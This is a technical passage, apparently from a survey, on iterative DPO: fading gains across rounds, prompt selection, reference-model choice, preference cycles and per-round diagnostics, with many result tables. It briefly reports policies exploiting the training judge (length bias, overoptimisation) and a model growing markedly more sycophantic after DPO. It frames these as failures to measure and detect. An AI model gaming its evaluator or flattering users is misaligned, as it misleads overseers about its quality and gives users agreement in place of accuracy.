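The first four rounds add 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 points, although each removes half of the failures it can affect. Even this pattern of shrinking gains is optimistic, because the fifth round would have to halve the failure rate again with about a sixth as many pairs as the first round had.

The 200 unsolved problems keep accuracy below 80 per cent. If the policy solved one of them once in 1,000 attempts, the developer would need about 690 samples for an even chance of getting at least one correct solution. Without that much sampling, progress on these problems depends on what the policy learns from other problems, or on correct solutions from another source.

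Reinforcement learning with GRPO has the same problem. It compares each response's reward with the average for its prompt, so a prompt whose responses all receive the same reward provides no useful gradient. In *VADE* (2025), the share of prompts with a useful gradient fell during training, until prompts without one dominated the batches. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which trained a much larger model, found prompts without a useful gradient early in training, when the policy was too weak, and late, when it was too strong. Drawing more samples per prompt reduced their frequency by 17 per cent.

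*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the extreme case by training on 190 MATH problems that a small Qwen model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, and only the KL penalty still affected the policy.

Removing such prompts after sampling gives cleaner batches, but the compute used to generate the responses has already been spent. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore predicts each prompt's difficulty before sampling and keeps those of intermediate difficulty. It updates the predictions during training because estimates made in advance become outdated as the policy improves. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives hard prompts more weight instead. The policy then found at least one correct solution for a larger share of training problems than it did with GRPO, and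 the difference persisted as training progressed.

### New problems in each round

*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of this problem in a DPO loop. Its method, PFPO, needs no known answers. The initial round treats GPT-4o's answers as correct, and later rounds use the policy's own most frequent answer. The pairs include partial solutions as well as complete ones. One run reused the same 300,000 problems in every later round, while another used about 160,000 new problems each time. The table shows accuracy on MATH in per cent.

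| Policy and problems | After the initial round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B, same problems | 66.7 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new problems | 55.0 | 55.9 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 57.4 | 57.8 |

Jiao and colleagues give two explanations for the plateau. One is that the labels stop improving. In a parallel programming experiment, the policy's majority vote decided the expected output of each test. The share of correct tests rose from 63 to 67 per cent after one round and then stayed there. The other explanation is that moderately hard problems run out. More problems become too easy, while the model still finds no correct solution to the hardest ones, so they provide no valid pairs.

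With majority-vote labels, the hardest problems can harm training. A pair forms whenever the answers disagree, so if the most common answer is wrong, the chosen response is wrong too.

The steadier gains with new problems fit the second explanation, but the comparison is weak. The two runs used different models and problem collections, and they gained similar amounts over the first three rounds, 1.5 and 2.0 points. The run with repeated problems ended with a fall from 68.6 to 68.2, which is well within the noise. The run with new problems also changed β and some sampling settings in its last two rounds. Its total gain of 2.8 points is larger than the noise, so the model trained on new problems did improve over the five rounds.

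New problems can also be hard to find. Mathstral-7B gained nothing from the problems used for Llama, and Jiao and colleagues attribute this to Mathstral having already trained on them. They also had too few good programming problems to use a new set each round, so they added new problems to the old ones.

### Choosing problems by difficulty

A developer with a large pool of problems can select ones that suit the current policy. In *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts*, Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran eight rounds of DPO on a pool of 400,000 mathematics problems. The baseline drew 20,000 problems at random each round. Their method, SAI-DPO, first tested the policy on a small sample and then favoured topics where the policy often failed. Both methods sampled eight solutions per problem and discarded problems that the policy always or never solved. SAI-DPO also discarded the easiest 30 per cent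 of the remaining problems.

For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, the average score on eight tests rose from 40.4 per cent to 52.0 with random problems and 53.7 with SAI-DPO, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across three seeds. SAI-DPO used 48,000 pairs, while the random baseline used 67,000. On three other models, SAI-DPO led by 0.8 to 1.8 points.

Difficulty made a much larger difference when Rao and colleagues deliberately chose the easier pairs. Training on the easier half scored 43.3 per cent, compared with 52.1 for the harder half. Keeping every usable pair scored 53.8, about the same as discarding the easiest 30 per cent. The average depends heavily on AIME24, which has only 30 problems, and on the other seven tests discarding the easiest pairs scored 1.4 points higher. Difficulty also has to be measured with the policy being trained. Ordering problems by difficulty measured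 with a stronger model gave 49.9 per cent, worse than choosing at random.

Better selection did not remove the limit. SAI-DPO improved faster than the baseline but also peaked earlier, and Rao and colleagues expect performance to level off as the supply of trainable problems shrinks.

### New and harder prompts for chat

Chat prompts have no success rate, but the spread of the judge's scores can serve a similar purpose. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called eva in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*. It measures the gap between the best and worst scores for each prompt, samples prompts in proportion to that gap, and has a language model rewrite them into new, often harder ones.

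The eva experiments used Gemma-2-9B-it, with 10,000 prompts per round. The table gives percentage win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.3 | 47.1 |
| One round of DPO | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| Second round, selected old prompts | 55.3 | 54.2 |
| Second round, new human prompts | 59.8 | 55.7 |
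| Second round, prompts rewritten by eva | 60.1 | 55.4 |

On Arena-Hard, new prompts clearly helped, whether people or a model wrote them. The second round with eva added 8.5 points, or 2.7 standard errors. On AlpacaEval, no second round made a noticeable difference, so a developer who used only that benchmark would have concluded that the gains had ended.

When Ye and colleagues reversed the rule and rewrote the prompts with the smallest gaps, the second round reached only 52.3 per cent on Arena-Hard, barely above the first. This supports the idea that contrast matters. But selecting prompts by the variance of their scores reached 54.8 per cent, even though variance usually rises and falls with the best-to-worst gap, so some of the differences between selection rules are probably noise. The 4.8-point advantage of rewriting prompts over selecting old ones is also within the noise.

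More recently, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with actively selected ones in online DPO, on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The selection rule favoured prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then took the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Selection alone did not consistently improve win rate, and it took about 20 times as long per cycle.

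One reason may be that a large difference in implicit reward means the policy already ranks the pair confidently. If that ranking is correct, DPO gives the pair little weight. Oh and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that a capable model's new responses are already informative enough for random choice to work well. This is most likely to hold early in a run, before easy prompts dominate.

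Active selection did make one fragile model, Gemma-2B, more stable. With one judge, random selection lowered the model's average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points (standard deviation 15.9 across seeds) because some runs collapsed. Active selection left the score almost unchanged.

### When chosen and rejected responses converge

In open-ended tasks, the judge can nearly always name a best and a worst response, so a round may have as many pairs as before but less to learn from each. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that this eventually stops self-rewarding training. Let h_c and h_r be the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses. Their theorem concerns the part of the DPO gradient that sets its direction:

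$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big\|\ \le\ C\,\|h_c-h_r\|$$

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters, and C is a finite constant that depends on the two representations. The proof assumes that each response corresponds to exactly one representation, and that the gradient of its log-probability changes smoothly with the representation. C is then the gradient's maximum rate of change along the straight line between h_c and h_r. As the two representations converge, the right side goes to zero. The weight σ(−m) is always below 1, so the whole gradient for that pair also goes to zero.

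The assumptions fit language models poorly. Text is discrete, so there is no smooth path from one response to another. The proof also does not account for training changing the representations. Two answers with the same meaning but different words can still give a sizeable gradient, because each raises the probability of different tokens. A better reason to expect learning to stall is that wording preferences vary between pairs. One pair may favour "large" over "big" and the next the reverse, so the updates largely cancel. Similar responses also make labels less reliable, and Razin and colleagues found that training on such pairs can lower the probability of both responses.

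Wang and colleagues found that over four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen and rejected responses became more alike, and the gap between their scores from GPT-4o-mini shrank by a factor of nine. Some of that shrinkage is unavoidable on a five-point scale once both responses score near the top. The policy's length-controlled win rate still rose by 0.5 points in the third round and 2.4 in the fourth, although neither gain exceeds the noise.

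### Bringing back old responses

Their remedy takes the two sides of each pair from different versions of the policy:

1. **Rejected responses from the past.** The current policy and the original supervised model each write seven responses, and the current policy scores them all. The best of its own becomes the chosen response. The worst of all 14 becomes the rejected one, and it usually comes from the weaker original model.
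2. **Chosen responses from the future.** DPO on these pairs produces a temporary, stronger model, which writes seven more responses. If the best of them scores higher than the chosen response, it replaces it.
3. **Final training.** The current policy, not the temporary one, trains on the improved pairs and goes on to the next round.

Each round needs two DPO runs, so Wang and colleagues compare two rounds of their method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

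| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| Past rejected responses only | 8.7 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 25.7 |
| Past rejected and future chosen responses | 8.7 | 20.5 | 27.9 | | |

Using past rejected responses accounts for most of the advantage. After four rounds, this change alone gave a lead of 5.8 points. The full method added another 2.2 points, which is within the noise. But gains still fell to 1.0 point in the fourth round, so loss of contrast was probably not the only cause.

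The full method also beat self-rewarding by 12.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 5.1 on Mistral-7B. Its lead on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was 3.1 points, which is within the noise, and it had no lead on the 3-billion-parameter model.

The rejected responses are now off-policy, and become more so with each round. They can still help because the difference in quality is larger, so even a weak judge labels more pairs correctly. The chosen responses also still come from the current policy or a close successor, so training raises the probability of answers that the policy can already write. Pan and colleagues gained little by making rejected responses worse, perhaps because their pairs already had plenty of contrast and labels from a separate reward model, whereas the self-rewarding pairs had little contrast and a weaker judge.

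The drawback of this method is that the label nearly always favours the newer model, so training moves the policy further from the original model in every respect, including any flaws it has acquired. One experiment suggests that this happened with length. With an external 13-billion-parameter judge, the second round raised the raw win rate from 31.3 to 35.4 per cent but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 26.6 to 19.9 per cent. Lowering the probability of responses that the policy has almost stopped producing also risks the squeezing effect, in which the lost probability goes to whatever output was already most likely.

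### Measuring lost diversity

When a policy's answers become less varied, most problems can stop giving pairs long before accuracy is high. Suppose that a policy solves each of two problems half the time. With eight samples per problem, each problem has a 99 per cent chance of giving both a correct and an incorrect answer, and so a pair. If training makes the policy almost always repeat one answer to each problem, it might solve the first 99 per cent of the time and the second 1 per cent. Its average accuracy is still 50 per cent, but each problem now has only an 8 per cent chance of giving a pair.

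For checkable answers, a developer can record the share of prompts whose sampled answers are all right, all wrong, or mixed, using the same prompts and sampling settings each round. For chat, they can track the number of distinct responses per prompt, after merging near-duplicates, and the spread of scores from a fixed judge. Entropy, which Lanchantin and colleagues tracked, takes less compute but also counts variety in wording.

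Correct answers can also become too alike, which leaves the policy with fewer approaches to try on harder problems. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, measure this by grouping successful attempts that use essentially the same strategy. If K attempts include U distinct successful strategies, and H is the entropy in bits of how the successes divide among them, then:

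$$\text{ESD}=\frac{U}{K},\qquad \text{H-ESD}=\frac{2^{H}}{K}$$

If six of eight attempts succeed and use three strategies equally often, ESD and H-ESD are both 0.375. If four of the six use the same strategy and the other two each use a different one of the remaining strategies, ESD is unchanged but H-ESD falls to 0.30. Both measures also fall when fewer attempts succeed, so they need to be reported with the success rate.

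Ko and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two game environments and a simulated shopping site. One offline round of DPO raised the average success rate from 66 to 68 per cent but lowered ESD from 0.36 to 0.31. Increasing the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 raised ESD to 0.39, while success fell to 67 per cent. This trades success for diversity, as they note, but the loss is small, so a higher temperature is a reasonable first remedy when samples become too alike.

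The paper's own method changes the training objective. When two actions both lead to success, it uses the reference model to set a target for their relative probability, so that neither counts as the loser. Trained on the same data as DPO, it reached a success rate of 76 per cent and an ESD of 0.40. The experiment covered only one round, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would last through repeated training.

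## Choosing the reference model and starting point for each round

Before each round, a developer chooses which model supplies the starting weights and which serves as the reference against which the DPO loss measures changes. Iterative DPO usually uses the latest policy for both, so the loss no longer includes the initial model after the first round.

The closed-form solution for DPO contains the reference model, the reward and β, but not the starting weights. If every round trained to its optimum, two runs with the same pairs and reference model would reach the same policy wherever they started. Real rounds stop well before that, so both choices matter:

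| Starting weights | Reference model | Effect on the round |
|---|---|---|
| Last policy | Last policy | Every margin starts at 0, and new movement adds to the old |
| Last policy | Initial model | The policy keeps its progress, but pairs it already orders correctly tend to start with little weight |
| Initial model | Initial model | A full restart, in which progress carries over only through the pairs and the judge |
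| Initial model | Last policy | The policy starts behind its reference and first has to catch up |

### How far each reference lets the policy move

Take two responses to one prompt whose rewards differ by a fixed amount. Let M_k be how much the log of their probability ratio has changed between the initial model and the policy after round k. Let R_k be the same change for the reference model used in round k. An ideal round adds Δ, the difference in reward divided by β, to whatever its reference model already has:

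$$M_k = R_k + \Delta$$

With the initial model as reference, R_k is always 0 and the total stays at Δ. With the last policy as reference, the total is kΔ, which is the earlier result that k rounds are equivalent to dividing β by k. Several options lie in between. The table gives the total movement as a multiple of Δ:

| Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
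| Initial model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half last policy, half initial model | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| Equal average of the initial model and all past policies | 1 | 1.5 | 1.83 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| Moving average: half last policy, half previous reference | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Last policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

The two "half and half" options differ in whether they limit how far the policy can move from the initial model. A moving average mixes the last policy with a reference that has itself moved, so it slows the policy but never stops it. Mixing the last policy with the initial model limits the total movement to Δ/(1 − α), where Δ is the movement in a single round and α is the last policy's weight in the mixture. This limit is 2Δ at α = 0.5 and 10Δ at α = 0.9.

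These figures assume the same reward in every round and averaging the models' log-probabilities. Developers normally average the models' weights instead, which gives a similar result only while the models are close together.

### Why small steps do not keep the policy close

When each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the KL divergence in each round can stay small while the policy moves far from the initial model. Suppose training changes one property of the responses, such as length, and this property follows a normal distribution with a constant spread. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared difference between their means, measured in standard deviations. A round that raises the mean by one standard deviation therefore has a divergence of 0.5 from its reference. After five such rounds, the divergence from the initial model is 12.5, or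 25 times as large.

If the five rounds had each changed a different, unrelated property, the total would be only 2.5, and rounds that reversed each other could bring it back to 0. A developer therefore can't infer the total from the separate rounds and has to measure it by sampling responses from the current policy and comparing their log-probabilities under that policy and the initial model. A larger β makes each step smaller but doesn't stop the steps from adding up.

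### The case for moving the reference

Keeping the initial model as the reference also has a drawback. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "stale reference" problem, in which the KL penalty grows as the policy improves until it prevents further progress. DPO has no separate penalty term, so it is more exact to say that the margins between preferred and rejected responses grow and the pairs get less weight in the gradient.

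A pair's weight in the gradient can fall close to zero before the policy has learned to prefer the chosen response. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) considers staged training in which the chosen responses in later stages are very unlikely under the original reference model. If the reference gives the chosen response a log-probability 100 lower than the rejected one, and β = 0.1, the margin reaches 5 when the policy has closed half of that gap. The pair's weight is then 0.7 per cent of its maximum, although the policy still gives the rejected response e^50 times the probability of the chosen one. Making the current policy the reference resets the margin to 0, so training on the pair can continue.

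In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) introduced trust-region DPO, which updates the reference model during a single offline run. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update replaces the reference at every step with a weighted average of the two, with weight α on the policy. They argue that once margins are large, the loss surface is almost flat, so training cannot easily reverse a fall in the probability of the chosen responses. The curvature contains the factor σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which falls from 0.25 at a margin m of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4. Updating the reference restores the curvature by reducing the margin.

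For a Llama-3-8B base model trained on UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate was 18.2 per cent with ordinary DPO, 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard ones. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 40.3, 43.5 and 42.8. The Instruct model's raw win rate rose more than its length-controlled rate, by about 9 points, so its responses probably also grew longer. The ordinary DPO figures come from another paper whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues reproduced, so small differences in training could account for part of the gap. The advantage was less consistent in their direct comparisons on Pythia models, with 500 prompts each. Hard updates beat ordinary DPO in five of six cases, and soft updates did so in three.

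The Llama runs used α = 0.8 at every step, which leaves the reference only a quarter of a step behind the policy on average. Margins therefore stay close to 0, and nearly every pair keeps its starting weight throughout. The learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the policy moves, since the reference no longer constrains it.

In the ideal solution, moving the reference on a fixed dataset is the same as lowering β. In practice, the two gave different results when Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model at several values of β. At large KL divergences from the initial model, GPT-4 gave higher quality scores to trust-region policies, whose reference moved during training, than to ordinary DPO policies at the same divergence. The path of training therefore seems to matter as well as the distance. But the trust-region policies also moved further at the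 same β, and their reference was updated within a single run on fixed pairs.

### Averaging past policies when labels are noisy

*TPMM-DPO*, from May 2026, applies averaging to repeated rounds with fresh responses. It trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on 12,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness data. It labelled the new responses with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, then flipped 10 per cent of the labels at random.

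With the last policy as reference, the length-controlled win rate fell from 28.7 per cent in the second round to 23.4 in the third. With an equal average of past models as reference, it reached 31.6 in the third round. The paper's own method learns a weight for each past model, choosing the weights that make the merged model favour the chosen responses. An entropy term stops one model from taking all the weight. With this method, the win rate reached 38.8.

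The paper also varied the share of flipped labels. These are win rates against the initial supervised model, in per cent, with GPT-4.1-nano as evaluator:

| Labels flipped | Last policy as reference, rounds 1 to 3 | Learned merging, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 → 62.0 → 63.9 | 58.2 → 66.1 → 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 → 61.5 → 59.7 | 56.8 → 62.9 → 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 → 55.4 → 53.2 | 53.0 → 57.4 → 58.9 |
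| 50% | 50.6 → 50.1 → 49.0 | 50.6 → 51.3 → 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 → 46.7 → 42.8 | 49.2 → 48.5 → 46.4 |

The test set has 1,000 prompts, so two win rates must differ by about 4.4 points to be significantly different in an unpaired test. By that standard, merging clearly helped in the third round at 0, 10 and 30 per cent noise. The ordinary loop's third-round falls in win rate at 10 and 30 per cent noise could be due to chance, although its 5.3-point fall in length-controlled win rate is probably real.

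The first row fits poorly with the paper's explanation that an updated reference carries noise from round to round. Without flipped labels, merging still led by 6.9 points, so it must do more than resist noise. Shorter movement does not easily explain that lead either, because the ordinary loop was still improving as it moved further. The averaged weights may make a better reference, or the policy may benefit from the extra fitting to preference data when the merging weights are learned. The comparison may also slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the reported entropy setting was the best of six, with results from 63.0 to 68.4 per cent. A DPO loss corrected for the rate of flipped labels reached 65.9 per cent without merging.

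Random flips also differ from most real labelling errors because they weaken a preference without changing its direction. If 95 per cent of labels would favour one response, flipping a tenth of them reduces that to 86 per cent. By contrast, a judge that overrates long answers makes the same mistake in every round, and each policy in the average will have learned some of it. Averaging should slow the growth of such a bias, but it can't remove it. The result from this one small model is a good reason to try averaging in a short loop with unreliable labels, but it is weak evidence that the reference model usually makes gains fade.

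### What happens when preferences go round in a circle

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse many rounds mathematically. They start with IPO, the squared-error relative of DPO, because its ideal update has a simple form even when no single reward can explain people's preferences. Their β is the inverse of the usual one, so a larger value means a larger move. With β in its usual sense, the update is:

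$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_0(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{\,s_t(y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the initial model and α is the last policy's weight in the reference. The score s_t(y) is the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from the round's data. A share λ of those data comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source.

Suppose that a prompt has three responses, and that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 75 per cent of the time. This can happen when A is clearer than B, B is more accurate than C, and C is friendlier than A. Let the last policy be the reference (α = 1), let all data be on-policy (λ = 1), and set β = 0.1. The policy starts by writing A 40 per cent of the time and B and C 30 per cent each. C does best against this mixture, with a score of 0.525, compared with 0.5 for A and 0.475 for B. The update multiplies C's probability by e^0.25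 relative to A's, and B's by e^−0.25. Repeating this gives, in per cent:

| After round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 39 | 26 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 65 | 95 |
| B | 30 | 23 | 21 | 37 | 76 | 83 | 35 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 38 | 54 | 53 | 19 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

C rises because A is common, then B rises because C is common, and then A returns. Every policy beats the one before it but can still lose to an earlier one. The seventh wins 58 per cent of comparisons with the sixth, but only 42 per cent with the second.

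Chen and colleagues prove that a balanced policy, which writes each response a third of the time, is unstable in such a cycle if:

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1$$

The constant a is the amount by which the preference exceeds one half, which is 0.25 in this example. When the last policy is the reference, α is 1 and the condition holds for any amount of on-policy data. When the initial model is the reference, α is 0, but the condition still holds here at β = 0.1 because the data continue to follow the policy. For the condition to fail, the developer would also have to take at least 31 per cent of the responses from the fixed source or raise β above 0.144.

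IPO is also guaranteed to converge to a single policy over repeated rounds, for any preferences and any starting policy, if α + λN/(2β) is below 1, where N measures how strongly preferences differ from 50/50. In the example N is 0.43, so with α = 0.5 and fully on-policy data, the guarantee requires β to be above 0.43.

### Collapse when preferences are clearly ordered

If people consistently rank the responses in a clear order, and their preference between two responses is stronger the further apart they are in that order, the policy instead concentrates on the best response. With the last policy as reference, that response's probability approaches 1 and entropy approaches 0. Keeping some weight on the initial model prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still nearly collapse when λ/(β(1 − α)) is large. The prompt then gives almost no useful pairs, even though the policy has found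 the best response.

The analysis extends to DPO, but DPO fits a Bradley-Terry reward, which cannot represent cyclic preferences. The fitted reward instead reproduces each response's average win rate against the sampled data, so it depends on what the developer samples. In the three-response cycle, DPO becomes unstable at a β four times as high as IPO does. If the preferences do follow the Bradley-Terry model, the ideal solution does not depend on sampling, and the policy's concentration depends only on the reward, β and the reference.

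The stability guarantee for DPO is too strict to help anyone choose settings. With four responses, half the data from a uniform source and α = 0.5, it requires β above 256.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory by simulating up to 3,000 rounds on small tables of preferences, without training a language model. They took sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on five attributes such as correctness and verbosity. For each pair of responses, they picked one attribute at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. Of the 7,497 sets, 4,924 were clearly ordered and 118 (1.6 per cent) were cyclic. Cycles were this rare even though comparing different pairs on different attributes makes them more likely, so they are probably not a common cause of fading gains.

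In the DPO simulations, the strength of the cycles depended mainly on β and the share of on-policy data, while the reference mixture made little difference. For ordered preferences, β again had the largest effect on entropy, and the reference had a weaker one. More on-policy data slightly raised the final entropy, contrary to what IPO theory suggests. If a policy alternates between styles, it therefore makes sense to try a larger β or mix some older responses into the training data before changing the reference.

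The theory treats every response as independent and assumes that each round reaches its optimum. Its values of β are therefore not recommendations for real training, and it can't predict which round problems will start in. In the worked example, A didn't become the most common response again until the sixth round, and most published runs end before that.

### A trait that grows when training continues

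*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* also compares continuing from the latest policy with restarting. Its labels always favoured the latest policy. The first round used 100 pairs to give Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait, and each later round used 40 to 160. GPT-4o-mini then scored, from 1 to 100, how strongly the trait appeared in answers to 12 questions.

When training continued from the previous round's policy, a mystical tone grew strongly, superstitious optimism grew in most settings, cynicism about people grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly grew at all. Traits also grew when the policy from two rounds earlier, instead of the original model, wrote the rejected responses.

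When each round restarted from the original model, the trait mostly stayed flat across rounds. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with 600 pairs per round, but the score stopped rising after the second round. That test also makes it less likely that the trait stayed flat simply because restarted policies received too few updates. With 160 pairs and two pairs per update, a restarted policy is never more than 80 updates from the original model, while a continued one can be several hundred away. With 600 pairs, the restarted policy received 300 updates in each round, and the trait still grew little.

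The experiment does not show whether the choice of reference or the choice of starting point prevented the growth, because each round used the same model for both. A run that started each round from the last policy but kept the original model as the reference would separate the two effects. A real judge might also be less one-sided, rewarding a little optimism but penalising a lot of it.

Diversity would have been a poor warning sign, because in the runs on superstitious optimism, the number of plausible next words at each step rose along with the trait. It fell sharply only in three runs with low β and many pairs, where the text also became incoherent.

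### Restarting or continuing

Restarting protects against errors stored in the policy's weights, and it was the most reliable option when Wolf and colleagues repeated RLHF with retrained reward models. Errors in the data or the judge remain after a restart, which is why the bias that Hahm and colleagues studied could still grow.

The result from RLHF also transfers only partly to DPO. PPO writes new responses throughout training, so a restarted policy can use the improved reward model at every step. A restarted DPO policy learns from pairs of responses, and the developer has to choose which model writes them. If the initial model writes new pairs and the judge has not changed, the round repeats the first one. If the latest policy writes them, they are off-policy for the restarted model, and training on such pairs barely helped in the tests by Tang and colleagues.

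Pooling the pairs from all rounds avoids relying on one source but takes more compute. Five rounds that each train on everything collected so far process 15 batches, compared with five for a loop that continues from the previous round's policy. The shuffling test by Tang and colleagues showed that the order of the pairs matters too, but replaying them in their original order would also restore any flaws the continued policy had acquired.

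Restarting therefore makes most sense when something outside the policy has improved, such as a retrained judge or a cleaner set of pairs. With a fixed judge, continuing from the last policy keeps the progress that a restart would discard. A reference that mixes in the initial model can then limit how far the policy moves from it in total. Using only the initial model as the reference is riskier, since Lanchantin and colleagues saw responses become extremely short when they did so in mathematics. No published experiment has compared these mixtures over many rounds of DPO on a large model, so the initial model's weight needs tuning, with the KL divergence from the initial model recorded for each value.

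## Finding the cause of a fading run and deciding what to do

When a round adds little, the cause could be the responses, the judge, the prompts, the reference model or the starting point, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, refreshing the responses more often helps if the pairs are stale, but it also lets the policy exploit a poor judge sooner. A developer can narrow down the causes by taking the same measurements every round, then repeating the disappointing round with one thing changed at a time.

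A fault in the training set-up can look just like bad data, so it is worth ruling out first. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. DPO training converged but left the model less accurate than before. The same recipe worked on an ordinary dense model, so the preference pairs were not the cause. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the sub-networks, because they had set these up for much higher learning rates. With the mechanisms switched off, DPO improved the model's responses and preserved its reasoning.

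### What to record each round

| Measurement | How to take it | What a change suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate under a second judge | Same prompts and opponent every round, with an evaluator not used in training | If it stalls while the training judge's scores rise, the policy is exploiting the judge |
| KL divergence from the initial model | Average log-ratio on the policy's own samples | A sharp rise with no gain in quality suggests overoptimisation; almost no rise means the round barely changed the policy |
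| Response length | Mean number of tokens | Steady growth suggests a length bias in the judge |
| Entropy | Average over the policy's own samples | A fall suggests that responses are becoming more alike |
| Share of prompts that yield a pair | Same prompts and number of samples every round | A fall means prompts have become too easy or responses too alike |
| Score gap within pairs | Same judge every round | A fall means there is less contrast to learn from |
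| Agreement between judges | A stronger judge relabels a few hundred pairs and may call a tie | More ties suggest similar responses; more clear reversals suggest errors by the training judge |

The trend is usually more informative than the level. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip about half of the mathematics prompts in each batch because the answers to each were all right or all wrong, yet training still worked well. Some loss of variety is normal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared published checkpoints on story writing using the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. Supervised training reduced it most. DPO then lowered it from 2.35 to 2.17 and PPO lowered it to 2.19, while iterative DPO preserved more variety. Low entropy doesn't necessarily mean that the policy can solve fewer problems. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the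 Allen Institute for AI, DPO lowered entropy but raised the chance that at least one of up to 32 attempts at a competition problem was correct.

If a stronger judge is right on 90 per cent of pairs, the training judge is right on 85 per cent, and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 78 per cent. If the training judge's accuracy falls to 65 per cent, agreement falls to 62 per cent. Judges that share a bias agree more often than judges with independent errors, so high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right.

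The choice of evaluator can also change which setting looks best. When Lanchantin and colleagues used GPT-4-1106 as the evaluator, refreshing every 5 steps scored lowest of the three refreshed chat runs. With GPT-4o it scored highest, and all three were within 1.3 points of each other. Offline training scored far below the refreshed runs with both evaluators, so that result is much safer to act on.

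A developer should also track any behaviour that training might damage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO, and that later reinforcement learning did not undo this. A win rate would not reveal such a change if the evaluator also rates agreement highly.

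### Changing one thing at a time

The tests start from the policy as it was before the disappointing round. The developer repeats that round unchanged as a control, then repeats it with one change, keeping the number of pairs and training steps the same.

Using equal numbers of fresh and old pairs matters because more pairs also mean more training. In *Olmo 3*, scores peaked at different amounts of preference data for different tasks and then fell, so the developers tuned the dataset size. A larger set of fresh pairs could therefore do better or worse than a smaller set of old ones just because training lasted longer.

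| Test | If the change helps, the likely cause is | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh responses instead of old ones, on the same prompts | Stale pairs | Fresh responses may also be better, longer or more varied |
| Same pairs, relabelled by a better judge | Labelling errors | The new judge may share the evaluator's tastes |
| New prompts instead of old ones | Too few informative prompts | New prompts may be harder or closer to the test |
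| Restarting from the initial model instead of continuing | Flaws stored in the policy's weights | The restarted policy has had less training, and the pairs are off-policy for it |
| A larger β | Moving too far from the reference model | A larger β may help only by ending useful training earlier |

To test for staleness, the developer should have the same judge label both the old and the fresh responses. The developer can then choose pairs from each set with similar lengths, chosen-response scores and score gaps. If the advantage of fresh pairs disappears after this matching, it came from their quality or length, not their timing.

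Relabelling leaves the responses unchanged, so it isolates the effect of the labels well. But it probably underestimates the benefit of a new judge, because the old judge picked the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and a better judge might have picked others. The relabelling judge should also be a different model from the evaluator.

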